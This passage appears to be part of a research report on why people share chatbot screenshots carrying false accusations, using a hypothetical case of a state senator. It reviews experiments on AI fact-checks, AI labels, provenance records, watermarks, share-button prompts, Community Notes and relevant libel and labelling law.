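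The result most relevant to Dana is that when ChatGPT gave an uncertain answer about a false headline, seeing that answer raised belief in the headline by 9.1 points and willingness to share it by 9.8. "I can't confirm this" may sound like "this could be true" to someone who had assumed the claim was nonsense. But the result rests on only two headlines, and the researchers had not planned the analysis. Chatbots that search the web now give uncertain answers about old news less often, but they could still give one in response to a new rumour about a state senator.

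Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, found that the signals that affect whether people believe a headline can differ from those that affect whether they share it. They asked 1,000 people to rate 21 political headlines from 0 to 10 on how accurate each one was and how likely they would be to share it. Some participants saw ChatGPT's verdict on each headline, from "accurate" to "inaccurate". Others saw labels from GroundNews, a service that classifies news by political leaning, or the same labels with left and right swapped. A control group saw no verdicts or labels.

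The GroundNews labels raised accuracy ratings the most, while ChatGPT's verdicts raised willingness to share the most. Even the swapped labels made headlines seem more accurate than no label did, so participants may have been reacting partly to an official-looking label. The same people rated both accuracy and their willingness to share, so one answer could also have affected the other.

Partisanship seems to affect sharing most when a chatbot's verdict is ambiguous. When ChatGPT called a headline "somewhat accurate", participants were nearly twice as likely to share it if it suited their side as if it suited the other. They may have read "somewhat" more generously when they liked the story. Across all the headlines, though, neither liberals nor conservatives preferred to share news that suited their side. This is unusual in research on the topic and makes the result hard to generalise.

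Partisans might ignore a verdict from the other side's chatbot. For *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo built one left-leaning and one right-leaning chatbot from GPT-5.1. They instructed each to reflect its side's principles, and each searched mainly news outlets on that side. In two studies, a total of 705 Americans rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted political headlines, questioned a chatbot about them and rated them again.

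| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first study | Change in trust, second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference. People gained less trust in a true headline when both the headline and the chatbot were far from their own views, but this didn't happen with false headlines. When the chatbots called a true headline false, people's trust in it fell about as much as it rose when the chatbots correctly called one true.

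Participants in the second study could choose their chatbot, and 89 percent of liberals and 64 percent of conservatives chose the one on their own side. Partisans evidently prefer a chatbot that shares their politics, even though one that doesn't can persuade them. This seems to conflict with the warning experiment, but He and colleagues only listed the outlets each chatbot used and never told participants outright that it was biased. They also measured only trust, so the study doesn't show whether people would share a false headline because a chatbot called it true.

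Hegemann's *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation* came closer to Dana's situation by using false claims that favoured the participants' own side. In September 2025, 1,450 Republicans used an imitation of Facebook with posts endorsing statements Trump had actually made, most of them misleading. Some posts had a correction credited to fact-checkers, other users or AI.

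Among participants who engaged with at least one post, 57.5 percent of the false posts without a correction drew a like, share or comment. A correction credited to AI lowered that by 2.3 points, and one credited to other users lowered it by 2.1. A correction credited to fact-checkers lowered it by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The AI correction therefore influenced these partisans at least as much as the fact-checkers' did, but it prevented only about one engagement in 25. Hegemann did not separate shares from likes and comments or measure belief, so some participants may have accepted the correction and liked the post anyway.

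In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than human fact-checkers. That could be true even if many of them distrust ChatGPT, because the corrections were attributed only to "AI", with no company named.

### Someone else to blame

Citing a chatbot may also reduce the backlash people face for saying something that annoys others. In *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026), Caramancion examined 100 replies to false claims about elections, vaccines, immigration, climate change and mass shootings. Half were corrections in the user's own words, and half called on Grok. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 people who wrote their own corrections (72 percent) had received at least one personal attack, compared with none of the 50 who called on Grok.

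The difference is too large to be due to chance, but Grok may not have caused it. People chose whether to involve Grok, and those who did may already have been more polite. Some of their replies only asked Grok whether the claim was true, which is less provocative than telling a stranger he is wrong. Angry users may also have directed their insults at Grok's answer, where the study would not have counted them.

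The sampling method could also have widened the gap. Caramancion included only corrections with at least one reply. If Grok's own answer counted as a reply, a question to Grok could enter the sample even if no person replied, while a correction in the user's own words needed a reply from someone. Even without these problems, finding no attacks in a sample of 50 is consistent with a true rate of about 6 percent.

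These users were also disputing false claims, while Dana is spreading an accusation. Still, she could use a similar excuse, and the Portuguese users who got Grok to insult politicians for them seemed to be relying on it. Suppose citing the chatbot cuts C, the guilt or embarrassment Dana expects, from 4 to 2. Her sum becomes 3 + 0.8 − 2 = 1.8, and she posts. Even a much smaller reduction would be enough, because the sum is above zero whenever C is below 3.8.

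If this hypothesis is right, accuracy prompts should work less well on chatbot screenshots than on headlines. In the base case, a reminder lowers Dana's sum from 3 to −0.2 when she is hurried, so she doesn't post. When C is 2, the reminder lowers her sum only to 1.8, so she still posts.

Nobody has measured whether C falls. Personal attacks are only part of C, since Dana may feel guilty even if nobody insults her, and her friends might mock her for believing a chatbot. Researchers could ask people how likely an accusation is to be true, then randomly assign them to consider posting it either in their own words or as a chatbot screenshot. If shifting the blame matters, people who think the accusation is equally likely to be true should be more willing to post it as a screenshot.

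### Legal responsibility for repeating the claim

The excuse works less well in American libel law, which generally treats someone who repeats a false and damaging accusation like the person who first made it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defamation, Responsibility, and Third Parties*, a legal blog post from the GPT-4 and Bard period, explains that neither naming the source nor saying one doesn't believe the claim is a general defence. Some courts protect neutral reporting of serious charges against public figures, but only when a responsible, prominent organisation made the charges. A chatbot is unlikely to qualify, and Dana is not neutral. The fact that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes doesn't help either. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk* points out that people can be sued for repeating rumours, even though rumours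 are also known to be unreliable.

The senator would have to prove more than a private citizen would. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court linked recklessness to serious doubts about the truth. Dana's doubts could therefore count against her, while her uncle's sincere belief would help him. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may protect them both, because it prevents courts from treating users of online services as the publishers of information that someone else provided. California's Supreme Court applied it in 2006 to a woman who had reposted another person's article. Whether a chatbot's answer counts as information from someone else is less clear, and the law would not cover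 an accusation that Dana wrote in her own caption. Leo has weaker protection than Dana if his questions and cropping helped create the false claim. Prominent critics want to narrow both rules, so the current law may differ.

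## Labels, provenance records and other changes to the interface

The chatbot could have shown Leo a warning that its answer was unreliable. The platform could add a label or correction to his post of the screenshot, or show Dana a question before she shares it. These changes might make her believe the bribe claim less, remind her of a doubt she had forgotten, weaken the influence of loyalty or make posting more embarrassing. Researchers have tested many of them, but on headlines, images and politicians' posts, so we can only infer how they would affect the sharing of a chatbot screenshot.

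### Labels that name AI as the source

An AI-origin label marks content as made by AI. It doesn't indicate whether the content is true, but it can lower belief if people distrust AI. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested such labels on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. In the first of two experiments, run in 2023, participants saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. ChatGPT had rewritten half of the 16. Some participants rated the headlines' accuracy, and others rated how likely they would be to share them.

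The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the two ratings, taken together, by 2.66 percentage points. It did so for both true and false headlines, even those written by a person. A "False" label lowered the ratings by 9.33 points.

In the second experiment, the label did no harm when participants read that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. It did harm when they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, and also when they got no explanation. People apparently assume that "AI-generated" means AI did everything.

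Dana already knows from a chatbot screenshot that AI wrote every word, so the label would add nothing. Her estimate of one in five already allows for chatbots making things up. If she expects the chatbot's supposed neutrality to impress the senator's supporters, her sum is 3.5 + 0.8 − 4 = 0.3, and a label that changes neither p nor C leaves it there. The label would be more informative if Leo had pasted the answer as plain text without naming the chatbot. But then the platform would have to recognise a single sentence as AI writing, and Leo could evade detection by rewording it.

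Naming ChatGPT as the source lowers trust a little, at least in a news article. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half, the article ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. That sentence lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general worry about misinformation. The researchers didn't ask about sharing.

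The survey took place in mid-2024, when about half of the respondents had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Respondents who had first read a short explanation of the technology marked the labelled article down less. The penalty may be smaller now that so many people use chatbots.

Political news may be a partial exception to the weak effect on sharing. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) told 207 Dutch participants that either a journalist or AI had written a headline about rising immigration or a gift to the national museum. Participants found the source less credible on both topics when it was AI. Naming AI had no overall effect on willingness to share, but it made participants less willing to share the immigration headline. The researchers suggest that people fear for their reputation if a political story they share turns out to be wrong.

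This result is fragile because it rests on one political headline and a small sample, and only about 41 percent of participants could correctly say afterwards whether a person had written what they read. The researchers also worded the immigration headline to favour neither side, whereas Dana has a partisan reason to overlook the risk.

### Labels that warn of harm

A platform could instead warn people that a post may mislead them. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared the two approaches in experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post containing a misleading AI-generated image that had circulated online. They said how likely they were to share the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated how much they believed the post's claim.

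In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations but left willingness to share almost unchanged, at −0.04. Labels that called the image manipulated, artificial or reviewed by fact-checkers, without mentioning AI, all reduced willingness to share. The "manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as the AI label.

The second experiment supports harm labels less clearly. Combining "generated using artificial intelligence" with a warning that the image "could mislead people" lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations. But the effects on sharing were smaller than in the first experiment, and many were no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The AI label alone again did little, and its effect on sharing (−0.07) could be chance. *It Works When It Works*, which reports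 two experiments with political images, found that AI labels changed who people thought had made an image, but not whether they thought it was true or said they would engage with it.

People who believe a post less but share it just as readily could be loyal to their side, in which case they don't need to believe the claim to share it. They could also be inattentive, and might notice the word "AI" without asking whether the claim is true. A harm label should work better on inattentive people because it mentions the danger of being misled.

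Dana would learn nothing new from a proposed warning on her screenshot such as "Chatbots sometimes invent accusations against real people". She would learn more from a label saying that fact-checkers had found no payment. If it lowered p from 0.2 to 0.05, her sum would fall from 0.3 to 3.5 + 0.2 − 4 = −0.3, and she wouldn't post. But someone must first check the claim, and Leo's followers can share it in the meantime. They can also take a new screenshot without the label. And if Dana is sharing the accusation because she thinks the senator is for sale, a label about one payment doesn't address that belief.

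### What a provenance record can prove

Someone who doubts the screenshot might want to know whether the chatbot wrote those words, what Leo asked it, and whether the senator took the money. A provenance record can establish at most the first two, because a record of a conversation can't show what happened between the senator and a building firm.

One kind of record is a content credential, a signed statement attached to a file. The program that makes an image records which tool produced it, computes a short code from the image's contents and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the code. If someone has altered the image, the codes won't match.

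A text watermark puts the evidence in the words themselves. In a common design, a secret rule divides the possible next words into favoured and unfavoured ones at each step, and the model leans slightly towards the favoured ones. A reader notices nothing, but a detector that knows the rule can count them. Suppose half the words in ordinary writing are favoured by chance, compared with 70 percent in watermarked writing. In a text of n words, chance produces about n/2 favoured words, with a standard deviation of √n/2. For a 200-word answer with 140 favoured words, that gives

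(140 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 5.7 standard deviations

which chance would almost never produce. But "The senator took $40,000 from a building firm" has only eight words. Six or more of eight would be favoured in about one ordinary sentence in seven, so the detector can't tell whether the chatbot wrote it. By cropping the answer to its most damaging sentence, Leo also removes most of the watermark.

A third option is a link to a copy of the conversation on the chatbot company's website. The copy can show the question as well as the answer, so readers would see if Leo had asked "Why did the senator take the bribe?"

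| Record | Did the chatbot write this? | What did the user ask? | Does it survive a screenshot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content credential | Yes, if the chatbot's company signs the file | Only if the record includes the prompt | No |
| Text watermark | Probably, if the text is long enough | No | Yes, if enough words are legible |
| Conversation link | Yes | Yes, within that conversation | No, unless the user adds the link |

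Even a complete record of one conversation leaves out any others Leo may have discarded before he got the answer he wanted. The record could also help him, because, as Wittenberg and colleagues point out, people may take information about origin as a sign of credibility even when it is weak evidence of truth. A mark reading "verified ChatGPT answer" might persuade Dana's friends that someone had verified the bribery claim. It would also strengthen her excuse, because she could prove that the claim came from the chatbot.

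### How a screenshot breaks the chain

When Leo takes a screenshot, his phone saves a new picture of whatever is on the screen. The signature stays with the original file, and the link stays in his browser. Anyone who receives the picture gets neither, and Leo could have edited or faked what it shows.

People have ordinary reasons for sharing screenshots. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) sorts examples from X, Facebook and Instagram by apparent motive. Some people want to carry a post from one platform to another, because Facebook, for example, shows little more than the address of a linked X post. Others want to keep evidence in case the author deletes the post, combine several posts, or circle a phrase and comment on it. Some want to discuss a post without giving its author more views. Others make fake posts as jokes, and these posts can exist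 only as pictures.

The study concerns screenshots of social media posts, and it doesn't estimate how common each motive is. Most of the motives it describes would apply to chatbot answers too. A picture of the answer fits into any feed or group chat, while following a link means leaving the app and reading a long conversation. A screenshot also preserves an answer that the chatbot might not give again. So a missing link is weak evidence that Leo is hiding something.

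Zaki and colleagues also describe a fabricated post, shown in a screenshot, in which a Florida doctor appeared to say that she wouldn't regret a COVID-19 vaccine even if it killed her. People harassed her online. A faked chatbot answer could harm the senator in the same way. Provenance records would help her, because the fake wouldn't have one, and people would then have a reason to ask whether the chatbot had said anything of the kind.

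Platforms also lose provenance records. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded material from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61 percent of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and they commonly stripped the signals afterwards. They labelled 33 percent of the posts on sensitive subjects that experts had identified as deepfakes. These figures are for images and videos. A screenshot of a chatbot's text is an ordinary picture of a screen, so a detector for AI-generated images would not be expected to flag it.

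One proposal is for a chatbot's share button to produce an image that always shows the question, the date and the model above the answer. Leo could still crop these details out, but people who don't mean to mislead anyone would share them by default.

### Asking people to credit their use of AI

Platforms could also rely on users to supply the record. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk and Karahalios, 2026) tested this idea with an experimental feed where people who post AI images can attach the original picture, the prompts, the chat log and a statement of purpose. Fifteen creators used it to prepare posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran, and 15 viewers judged posts with different kinds of disclosure.

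In 26 of 135 judgements, a viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust that the image was authentic. For an invented image of a world leader, average comfort with the disclosure was 3.53 out of 5, while average trust was 1.73. Provenance records should work this way, because learning that someone generated a picture is a good reason not to treat it as evidence.

The records were unreliable. One image came without a chat log, yet three creators attached a conversation link to it, and all three links belonged to other images. Only 21 of the 45 submissions included a substantial account of the prompt. The creators had no obvious motive to mislead anyone, but Leo does, and he could attach a harmless conversation to a damaging screenshot, knowing that few people would open it.

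Viewers said they were less likely to share a fully AI-generated image (1.33 out of 5) than a real one (3.40), but the images showed different things, so the disclosure may not explain the difference. The study had 15 viewers and included no partisan claims about politicians, so it is weak evidence of how people like Dana would behave.

### Confidence and sources inside the chatbot

The chatbot could show how confident it is in the answer, or list the sources behind it, before Leo has anything to post. Low confidence might make him believe the answer less or bring a doubt to mind, and a missing source would show that nobody had reported the bribe.

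In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such indicators by showing each of 5,151 American AI users a smartphone screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons or cautious wording, and others had no indicator.

The indicators had only small effects on trust. People trusted answers with a confidence label or source icons slightly more than answers with a percentage. After participants learned whether the answer was right, the indicators made no detectable difference. Without that knowledge, people could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, rating their accuracy 3.78 and 3.63 out of 5, respectively.

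Percentages are also easy to misread. In interviews with eight users, some took "85% confidence" to mean an 85 percent chance of being right, while others thought it meant that 85 percent of the answer was accurate or came from the cited source.

The experiment didn't ask about sharing, and nobody's reputation depended on the answers. But in a separate survey of 1,000 users by the same team, 52 percent said they double-check AI answers partly to make sure the answers are accurate before passing them on. Better sources could help those people but would do less to stop Leo, who can crop out a low score or keep asking until he gets a high one. A high score on a false accusation would help him spread it.

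A chatbot could make cropping harder by putting the doubt in the same sentence as the accusation, for example "I found no report that the senator took any money". This is also a proposal, and the wording would need care because an uncertain verdict from ChatGPT seemed to make false headlines more believable in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues.

### Questions, delays and blocks at the share button

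A question at the share button is an accuracy prompt shown just as people post. Accuracy prompts have modest effects on the sharing of headlines, and an experiment in *The Misleading count* found an even smaller effect when the question appeared on the post itself. The participants were 905 Democrats and Republicans who saw invented posts in which their own side's politicians made inaccurate claims. The question reduced the number of people likely to share by an estimated 5 percent, but the true effect could be anywhere from a 16 percent reduction to a 6 percent increase.

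For a chatbot screenshot, the question should be whether the bribe happened, because Dana could truthfully call the post accurate if it shows what the chatbot said. If she is in a hurry, a short delay might give her time to notice her doubt, though she might also spend that time writing a better caption.

Blocking the share button makes sharing harder. In a British experiment from the same paper, with 804 Labour and Conservative voters, some posts carried Twitter's tag for misleading posts, which stopped people from replying, sharing or liking. The researchers asked participants whether they would pass the post on some other way, such as by screenshot. The tag reduced the number of likely sharers by 34 percent, more than any other measure in the paper, but about two-thirds of the people who would have shared an ordinary post said they would probably find a way around the block. The tag also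 labeled the post as misleading, so the experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from the extra effort.

### When fellow partisans call a post misleading

*The Misleading count* tested a measure meant to work through party loyalty. A number next to the likes showed how many people had tagged the post as misleading. Half of the participants read that the number counted only supporters of their own party, and the other half that it counted users in general.

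A count of fellow partisans who called a post misleading reduced the number of people likely to share it by about 25 percent, and a count of users in general reduced it by 12 percent. Both counts mention that the post may be misleading, so a reminder about accuracy can't explain the difference. The identity account can, because disapproval from allies threatens the approval that people hope to gain by sharing. If that disapproval raised Dana's C from 4 to 4.5, her sum would fall from 0.3 to −0.2.

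But allies' opinions can also change what Dana believes. She may dismiss complaints from the senator's supporters as partisan, yet think that people on her own side wouldn't object to a useful accusation unless it were false. Their objections would then lower p instead of raising C. The experiments didn't measure belief after participants saw the count, so they can't separate the two effects.

The measure worked no less well on people who felt a deep personal bond with their party or its leader, contrary to what the identity account might predict. In Britain, however, it made no difference whether the count came from fellow partisans. The size of the count also had little effect. Raising it from 20 to 80 percent of the number of likes reduced willingness to share by only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

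The researchers made up the counts, but on a real platform fellow partisans would have to produce them. Dana's friends may not want to tag a post that hurts the senator, whatever they think of it. Organised groups could also pretend to belong to the other party and tag its true posts. Leo could get around the count even more easily by uploading the same screenshot again, which would start it back at zero.

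### Community Notes, including those written by AI

X uses a different kind of crowd judgement, called Community Notes, in which users write short corrections with sources and other users rate them. A note appears under a post only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. A note on Leo's post could say that no court record, news report or official filing mentions a payment. It could make people less likely to believe the post, remind them to think about accuracy and make the post more embarrassing to share. Dana would also find the note harder to dismiss as an attack, because it needs support from her own side to appear.

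Since 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built such a program and ran it on X for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes, and they used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral users rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones. Among right-leaning users, the estimated advantage was only about 0.01.

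The platform showed the public only 18 percent of the human notes and 13 percent of the AI notes. The AI figure is lower partly because AI programs may write a note only after enough users have flagged a post, so their notes often arrive later and collect fewer ratings. The program had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and the same may be true of chatbot screenshots.

The study measured how people rated the notes, not whether they shared the posts, though Li and Bakker cite earlier research that links community notes to less spread. An accusation against a state senator is hard for any person or machine to fact-check on the first day, because there may be nothing to cite yet. A note on Leo's post also wouldn't appear on a copy in a private group chat, but it would give the senator's supporters something to link to when the screenshot turns up again.

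### What the law requires in December 2026

Several governments now require AI labels, but the rules mostly apply to the companies that generate content and the people who publish it professionally. In the European Union, the main rule is Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated images, audio, video and text. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now covers both old and new chatbots.

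The chatbot's company must add the mark, which doesn't have to be visible to Dana. Leo's copy of the sentence will lack a credential, and a watermark may be too weak to detect in so short a text. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that many machine-readable marks are still easy to remove.

Some users of AI must also tell readers they used it. According to the European Commission, this duty covers deepfakes and text published on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* explains that a superficial check doesn't count as review, and that a person or organisation must also take editorial responsibility. A campaign worker who pasted the chatbot's accusation into a party newsletter without reading it might have to disclose where it came from. Dana wouldn't, because the Act exempts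 people acting in a purely personal capacity. If she posted the screenshot for a campaign, the chatbot's name in the picture would already give people most of the information a disclosure is meant to provide.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, and it lists prominent labels for deceptive images, audio and video as one way to do so. That wording doesn't mention text.

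Rijsbosch and colleagues list China and California among the other places where marking AI content is a legal obligation. Wittenberg and colleagues describe California's AI Transparency Act as covering images, video and audio, so it doesn't apply to a copied text answer. China's rules, which took effect in September 2025, cover text and require users to declare AI-generated content when they post it, so on paper they do apply to a copied answer. But Dana would learn nothing new from a declaration that AI wrote the accusation, because the screenshot already shows that.

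### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ most in the effects they predict from adding a question at the share button and from showing a count of complaints from fellow partisans. The predictions in the table are for a screenshot that names the chatbot and contains a false accusation. "Tested" means that an experiment measured willingness to share some other kind of content.

| Measure | Evidence on sharing | If people aren't thinking about accuracy | If loyalty outweighs accuracy | If they share for the larger point |
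|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-origin label | Tested; little or no effect in most studies | Little effect | No effect | No effect |
| Harm or "false" label | Tested; small reductions, not always clear | Reduces sharing | Works only if it adds embarrassment | Little effect |
| Provenance record | Proposal for chatbot text | Little effect unless people open it | Works only if it exposes Leo's question; may strengthen the excuse | No effect |
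| Confidence or source indicator | Tested for trust, not sharing | Low confidence reduces sharing | Little effect | Little effect |
| Question at the share button | Tested; small or uncertain reductions | Reduces sharing | Little effect | Little effect |
| Delay at the share button | Proposal for chatbot text | May reduce sharing | Little effect | Little effect |
| Blocked share button | Tested together with a warning; 34% fewer likely sharers | Reduces sharing | Reduces it less, because committed people find another route | Reduces it less, for the same reason |
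| Community Note | Earlier research links notes to less spread | Reduces sharing | Works if allies accept the note | Works only if the note disputes the larger point |
| Misleading count from fellow partisans | Tested; about 25% fewer likely sharers | Reduces sharing, but no more than a count from all users | Reduces sharing more than a count from all users | Works only if allies seem to reject the larger point |
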